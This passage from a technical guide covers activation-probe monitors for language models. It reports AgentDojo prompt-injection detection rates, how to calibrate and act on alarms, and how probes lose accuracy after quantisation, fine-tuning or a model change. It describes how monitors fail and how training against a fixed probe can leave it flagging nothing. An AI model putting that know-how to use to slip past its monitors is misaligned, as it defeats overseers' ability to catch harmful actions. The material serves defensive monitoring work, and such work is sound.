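The AgentDojo test also included a secondary monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole prompt. It had the best AUROC in that test, 0.92, measured on single attempts. At the threshold for a 5% limit, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an attack, and at the threshold for 10% it caught four.

Suppose, for example, that 100 harmless attempts have different scores, and every harmful attempt scores above 92 of them but below the other eight. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold low enough to catch a harmful attempt also flags those eight harmless ones. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the monitor can't catch any harmful attempts. Grouping attempts into cases makes the limit even harder to meet, because a case can contain up to ten harmless attempts, and one high score among them causes a false alarm.

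The main AgentDojo monitors had a different problem. Their thresholds were meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but the rate was 18.7% for the activation monitor and 20.0% for both the text monitor and the combined monitor. The activation monitor raised 14 false alarms in 75 cases, when about four would be typical. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more would have been 0.17%. The two sets of tasks must therefore have differed in some way that affected the scores, even though the agent and the attack were the same.

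The few successes at the 5% limit all came from tasks involving the messaging service Slack, one of four groups of tasks. An operator who knew only the overall rates could wrongly assume that the monitor protected all four groups equally.

The web-agent test had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit. Gao's procedure therefore did not set a threshold, although the monitor's AUROC was 0.874.

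By the contract's standards, the first two tasks reached the second level and the other two only the first. None reached the third.

An additional experiment on the refusal data suggests that choosing a probe by its AUROC can mean rejecting one that works better at the chosen false-positive limit. Gao retrained the monitor to do well at false-positive rates below 10%, ignoring higher rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the monitor caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results before retraining, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection much worse, so the result is only a reason to try the method.

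These results are also too limited to show that activation monitors generally fail. Gao had planned for at least 40 positive AgentDojo cases and got 38. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered a single type of attack. The text methods had help from a larger Qwen model, so the comparison doesn't show which approach needs less compute. Since Gao had already seen earlier results for the high-stakes and refusal data, only the two agent tests truly tested a plan made in advance.

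The choice of ten attempts per case also matters a lot. It suits a system that retries tasks, but many agents try only once. Gao re-ran the analysis ten times with one attempt per case. Only four of these runs had enough harmless cases to set a 5% threshold. At the 10% limit, the combined monitor caught between 0% and 95.7% of attacks, depending on the run, and with so few cases this variation could be due to chance.

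### Can activations reveal more than the text?

Gao also gives a short argument that activations contain no information beyond the text the model has read. The model computes its activations from that text with fixed weights. Anyone who has the text and the weights can repeat the computation, so any rule that uses activations is also a rule that uses text:

```
activation          = f(text)
rule(activation)    = rule(f(text))
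```

Once the text is known, the activations provide no additional information, in the information-theoretic sense, about anything else. An ideal reader of the text would therefore do at least as well as the best possible probe. This extends Denamganaï's result about facts that the transcript settles to uncertain outcomes, such as what the agent will do next.

The argument applies only if "text" means everything the model has read. A text monitor often sees less than that. In the sabotage tests, for example, it could not read the agent's system prompt. The argument also assumes that the reader knows the weights. If two models deny having a hidden goal in identical words, a reader without the weights cannot tell which one has it.

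Where the argument does apply, a probe can still be useful, since no real text monitor is an ideal reader and the probe reuses computation the model has already done. In Gao's setup, copying one layer's activations added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, which would be 1.4 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter model.

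Claims about this advantage need a fair comparison, but many published comparisons set a trained probe against a language model not trained for the task. Raghav tested a probe against both a model of that kind and a simple word-counting classifier trained on the same labelled outputs as the probe. The untrained monitor had an AUROC of 0.75, the word counter 0.96 and the probe 0.98. The last two are too close to separate with 38 leaks, so nearly all of the probe's apparent advantage came from the labels. All the leaks came from six rather similar scenarios, which probably helped the word counter. Even so, a team that skips this baseline can't know whether it needs activations at all.

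Combining a probe with a text classifier can also help, as it did for high-stakes conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for Anthropic's jailbreak detectors, where a probe added useful information to a fine-tuned text classifier with negligible extra computation.

### What happens after an alarm

The precision a monitor needs depends on what the operator does when it raises an alarm. An alarm is worth acting on if:

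```
precision × benefit of a correct response  >  (1 − precision) × harm of a needless one
```

With 80 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, blocking every flagged request makes sense only if the benefit of stopping one harmful request outweighs the harm of blocking about 125 harmless ones. That may be true when the probe looks for requests for help with biological weapons, but it is hardly true when it looks for rude language.

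*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) calculates this break-even point for a monitor that looks for errors in a model's reasoning. When the monitor flags a step, the software inserts a marker that prompts the model to reconsider. With Llama-3.1-8B, inserting the marker into sound reasoning lowered accuracy by 13 to 23 percentage points, depending on the marker. At least 56% to 59% of the alarms therefore had to be correct for the method to help. In another case, more than 70% of the alarms could be wrong and the method would still improve the results, because needless reconsideration did less damage.

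Each alarm should have a named response, with a threshold chosen for that response. Raghav suggests a low threshold for sending an output to a second check and a much higher one for stopping the agent. The second check should use information the probe didn't have, such as the draft reply. Raghav tested stopping the agent only when the probe and a text monitor reading the same input both raised an alarm. The best pair caught 9 of 38 leaks, compared with 10 for the probe alone.

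Anthropic and OpenAI also use probes as the first stage of a larger system. Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's full system on real traffic in a "shadow deployment", where a classifier scores requests but takes no action. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier system without probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five stages for monitoring the company's internal use of its models: activation probes, a model that reviews flagged cases, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

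A shadow deployment is also a sensible first step for a small team. When harmful requests are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the share of traffic that raises an alarm gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate without any labeling. In the opening example, the monitor flags 1.008% of requests, and its false-positive rate is 1%.

### How many alarms can people review?

Reviewing 10,079 alarms at five minutes each takes 840 hours. Two people who each spend six hours a day on reviews can handle 144 alarms a day. If the service receives a million requests a day, the monitor can send reviewers only 0.014% of them. The team could set the threshold to produce that many alarms, then measure how many harmful requests the monitor still catches. If it catches too few, the team needs more reviewers, a better monitor or an automatic second stage.

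Ranking the alarms helps when there are too many to review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying and gives it a priority score for human review. With Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Self-assessment doesn't read activations directly, but a probe's alarms can be ranked in the same way, using the scores it already produces. Reviewers can then start with the most likely cases, though a probe's score measures its confidence and is a poor guide to how much damage a request could do.

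### Logs, audits and an untouched test set

For every alarm, the operator should log the score, the threshold, the versions of the model and probe, the response and the reviewer's verdict. The log should also record requests that the monitor failed to score. Without these entries, the operator can't tell whether a day without alarms means that the probe found nothing or that it was broken, or calculate how many alarms were real.

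Alarm logs don't record the harmful requests that the monitor missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged requests rarely finds them when harm is rare. In the example, 20 harmful requests remain among about 990,000 unflagged ones, so a reviewer who reads a random 1,000 has a 2% chance of finding any. The operator learns more by regularly sending known attacks through the live system and counting how many raise an alarm. This measures detection only for kinds of attack that someone has thought of, so random checks are still worth some time.

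The final evidence should come from a test set that nobody used to choose the layer, the pooling rule, the threshold or any other setting. For the AgentDojo test, Gao fixed all of these in advance, recorded digital fingerprints of the thresholds, and then used the test data once. Gao kept crashed attempts in the results, because selectively removing or repeating them could have improved the numbers. A team that changes the probe after seeing its test results needs a new test set for the next version.

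The number of positive cases limits how precisely such a test can measure a monitor's detection rate. If a monitor catches about 80% of 38 cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points. Reducing that margin to five points takes about 250 independent positive cases. To also certify a 1% false-alarm limit, a team needs at least 299 harmless cases to set the threshold and a separate set to check that the limit holds.

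## Does a monitor keep working after the model changes?

A probe's test results apply to one version of one model. Teams that run open-weight models often compress them, train them further or switch to a newer release, and each of these changes alters the activations the probe reads. The probe may still rank harmful requests above harmless ones, but its old threshold can produce a very different number of alarms.

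Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training pairs of small matrices and adding their products to the original weights, which stay fixed. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model.

### How a probe can lose a property that is still there

In an invented example, activations have only two coordinates. Harmless requests form a round cloud centred on (0, 0) and harmful ones a round cloud centred on (2, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that reads only the first coordinate has an AUROC of 0.92. With a threshold of 2.33, it flags 1% of harmless requests and 37% of harmful ones.

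Fine-tuning might rotate the harmful cloud by 60° around the origin, which moves its centre to (1, 1.73). The clouds are still the same distance apart, so a new probe along the line between them would also reach an AUROC of 0.92. The old probe uses only the first coordinate, where the centres now differ by 1, so its AUROC falls to 0.76. In general, after a rotation of θ, the separation along the old probe's direction is cos θ times what it was.

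Fine-tuning might also move both clouds by the same amount. This leaves the AUROC unchanged but pushes requests across the threshold:

| Change | AUROC, old probe | FPR, old threshold | TPR, old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| Harmful cloud turns by 30° | 0.89 | 1% | 28% |
| Harmful cloud turns by 60° | 0.76 | 1% | 9% |
| Both clouds move by (1, 0) | 0.92 | 9% | 75% |
| Both clouds move by (−1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% |

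*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an extreme case of this movement. When researchers fine-tuned a model against a fixed probe, the harmful examples moved across the probe's boundary until it flagged none of them, although a new probe could still have separated the two classes.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then left them unchanged while updating the models. The four monitors were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse, as opposed to harmless ones with similar wording.

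The twelve updates were five quantisation methods, three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and privacy), the same three adapters merged permanently into the weights, and one QLoRA safety adapter. Duan tested six layers and trained five probes per layer, each on a different sample of the data. This gave 2,520 test cells, fewer than a full grid because three of the quantisation methods had no public Gemma version.

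| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the adapters made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the new weights, not from how the server applies them. Part of the difference between QLoRA's higher figure and LoRA's may come from the training data, because the QLoRA figure comes from a single safety adapter, while the LoRA figure averages over three adapters.

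The monitors also differed a lot:

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

Duan suggests that personal data is a fine-grained feature of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad concept like harm. The privacy adapter also trained the models to rewrite text containing personal data, which probably changed the activations that the personal-data probe reads. But the refusal probes stayed fairly stable under the safety adapter, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it.

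AUROC seems to understate the damage. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 AUROC but nearly 12 percentage points of detection at a 1% false-positive rate. The detection figures in the last column are rough because the test sets had only about 150 harmless examples (about 75 for the refusal monitor), and 1% of 150 is one or two requests.

Most of the information was still in the activations after the update. Duan trained new probes on the updated model in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

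### Realignment without labels

If the information has only moved, a team can try to move it back. Realignment needs a set of prompts but no labels. The team runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then reads the converted activations:

```
A · h_new ≈ h_old
score = w · (A · h_new) + b
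```

In the two-dimensional example, A would turn the plane back by 60°. One matrix per layer serves every probe on that layer.

Duan tried realignment on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The update had lowered the AUROC of the personal-data probes by 0.13 to 0.15. Realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the benefit came from matching the two models.

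The definition of a repair was lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, so one that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and recovered to 0.71 would qualify. The reported averages are much better than that, but they come from two small models. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells also come from only eight adapters, four per model, so they are far from independent. Nobody has shown that realignment works as reliably on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

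### Thresholds fail before AUROC does

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how many false alarms the old thresholds raise on an updated model, which Duan didn't do. They tested probes that detect harmful prompts, using 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the old model and kept it for the new one.

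In 10 of 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled, yet none of the 18 probes needed attention by Duan's criteria. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral-7B v0.1 changed from the base model to the chat version, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. In another test, the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

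The size of the update seems to matter. The false-positive rate rose almost sixfold between OLMo 2's base model and its first stage of chat training, but the four later training steps tested in OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 changed it by less than a quarter. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in the directions of probes trained at each stage of OLMo. The directions from the stages after base training were nearly identical to each other, with cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion one. However, the sixfold rise may have another cause, because the prompt format changed from raw text to a chat template at the same step.

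Resetting the threshold brings the false-positive rate back close to its target. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and used the scores to set a new threshold with a target false-positive rate of 1%. In all nine tests, the average rate on other harmless prompts came within about 2% of the target. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore lost detection. For the Mistral base model, detection ended at 35%, down from the original 40%. The stored prompts also have to be harmless. When the researchers replaced ten of the 1,000 with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

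The threshold still needs to be reset after realignment. With the old threshold, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests using a regularised least-squares map, and in 13 using a pure rotation.

A new threshold also can't fix a probe that no longer separates the classes well. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), fine-tuning on a few examples compromised the models' safety training. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.602 to 0.713, though some probes got worse. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts, and guessing would give 0.5.

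### From a base model to a distilled one

Distillation trains a model on text written by a stronger one, which is a much bigger change than adding a small LoRA adapter. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then ran each probe unchanged on the developer's chat version of its base model and on a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Based on the angle alone, the probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available to a new probe on the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%. The angle was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked, probably because part of the turn was in directions that the probes don't read.

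Applying the probes to requests from another dataset hurt their performance more than changing the model did. At the default threshold, the probes flagged harmless prompts that sound dangerous 29% to 42% of the time on the base models and 38% to 68% of the time on the distilled models. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other dataset.

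These stable AUROCs are consistent with Duan's results, where the refusal probes, which also used XSTest, were the most stable. But in another study, XSTest probes on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC after LoRA or QLoRA training on refusals. The studies used different layers, tokens and training data, and nobody has worked out which difference matters. A team therefore has to test its own probe rather than rely on a published result for a similar update.

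### Relative representations

That study is Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, which presents a way to move a probe to an unrelated model. Two such models can have activations of different lengths, so the old weights may not even fit. The method describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors:

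1. Run 300 or 600 anchor texts through the model and join the activations from all layers into one long vector per anchor.
2. Do the same for the new text.
3. Calculate the angle between the new vector and each anchor's vector.

```
r(x) = [ angle(g(x), g(a_1)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k)) ]
```

The probe's input is the k angles between a text's vector and the anchors, so it has the same length for every model. If a text has the vector (2, 1) and the anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the angles are 27° and 63°. Rotating all three vectors together leaves the angles unchanged. The angles will be roughly the same in a different model if it represents the same texts as similar.

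The researchers trained probes on some models and tested them on others without using any labels from those other models. For the table, they chose the source model whose probe transferred best to the other models they already had labels for.

| Task | AUROC, probe trained on the same model | AUROC, transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU (two choices) | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA (two choices) | 0.891 | 0.731 |
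| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Some transferred probes failed completely, which the averages don't show. On TruthfulQA, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B performed close to chance. A maths probe transferred to GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.524, although one trained on that model reached 0.787. The information was present in the model's activations, but the transferred probe didn't detect it, and discovering this would have required labelled examples from the new model. Losses were also larger at a strict threshold. At a 10% false-positive rate, the transferred maths probes recognised 39% of correct solutions, compared with 49% for probes trained on the model they were tested on.

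The method also helps a probe keep working after the same model is updated. After the LoRA and QLoRA training on refusals, probes using angles to all the anchors lost 0.001 to 0.042 AUROC, at most about half as much as ordinary probes. Recalculating the anchors with the updated model did not reliably help.

A simpler method may work better. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) fitted a rotation between two models using 600 unlabelled sentences and applied it to a difference-of-means probe. They tested 30 pairs of models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. On three tasks where the label depends only on the input, the probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the amount by which the original AUROC exceeded 0.5. On XSTest, at a 5% false-positive rate, the rotated probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts. Relative representations with the same type of probe caught 41%, and a probe trained on the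 new model caught 86%.

More flexible maps matched the 600 sentences more closely but transferred the probes less well, because they shrank directions that some probes need but that vary little in ordinary text. Rotation also worked less well for sycophancy, where AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71. This is partly because different models give in to users on different questions, so a label that is right for one model can be wrong for another.

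A new probe trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples, depending on the task, did as well as an old probe rotated to fit the changed model, so transfer saves little labelling. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts still exist.

### A maintenance rule

A team should test the monitor again after any change to the weights, the chat template or the system prompt. Quantisation is less risky, but the team should still retest after it. In Bakker and Louizos' tests, 4-bit weights lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 0.036 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by only 0.002 on the 7-billion one. After changing the serving engine, number format or GPU setup, the team should run the numerical checks described earlier, such as counting how many verdicts change.

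The test requires data that the team saved before the update:

- **Harmless requests** from the traffic the monitor runs on, with their old scores. At a 1% false-positive rate, 1,000 requests give about ten alarms, which is enough to notice a rise to 30 but not to 12. A 0.1% limit needs about ten times as many.
- **Labelled texts** for training and a separate labelled test set. Stored activations can't replace the texts, because the new model has to read them again.
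- **The old model**, or its activations on a set of neutral prompts, in case realignment is necessary.

The team runs the stored requests through the updated model with the old probe and threshold, and compares both error rates with limits it chose in advance. If both are within the limits, the monitor can stay as it is. If the false-positive rate has changed, the team resets the threshold on one part of the harmless requests and checks it on the rest. If the team needs a guarantee, it uses the certification rule from the previous section to do this.

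If detection is too low at the new threshold, retraining the probe is usually better than realigning it for a team that still has its labelled texts, although Duan recommends trying realignment first. Running 2,000 texts of 1,500 tokens each through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about five minutes at the speed assumed in the earlier budget. Realignment also requires running prompts through the new model, and it keeps a probe designed for the old one. Realignment makes sense when the team has had to delete the texts or never had them, for example because another company trained the probe. The team needs to reset the threshold after either repair.

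Labels that describe the input, such as whether a request is high-stakes, remain valid after an update, but labels that describe the model's behaviour may not. A probe that predicts refusals or sycophancy needs new replies from the updated model and new labels for them, and collecting these can cost far more than the computing.

If the new model is unrelated to the old one, the team should plan to train a new probe. While data for it is being labelled, the team can use a transferred probe, but only to choose which requests get a second check.

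Until the tests are complete, the team can either delay the update or switch off automatic blocking and use a text monitor instead. If the retrained probe still doesn't meet its limits, or the team has too few labelled cases to check whether it does, the team should withdraw the probe.
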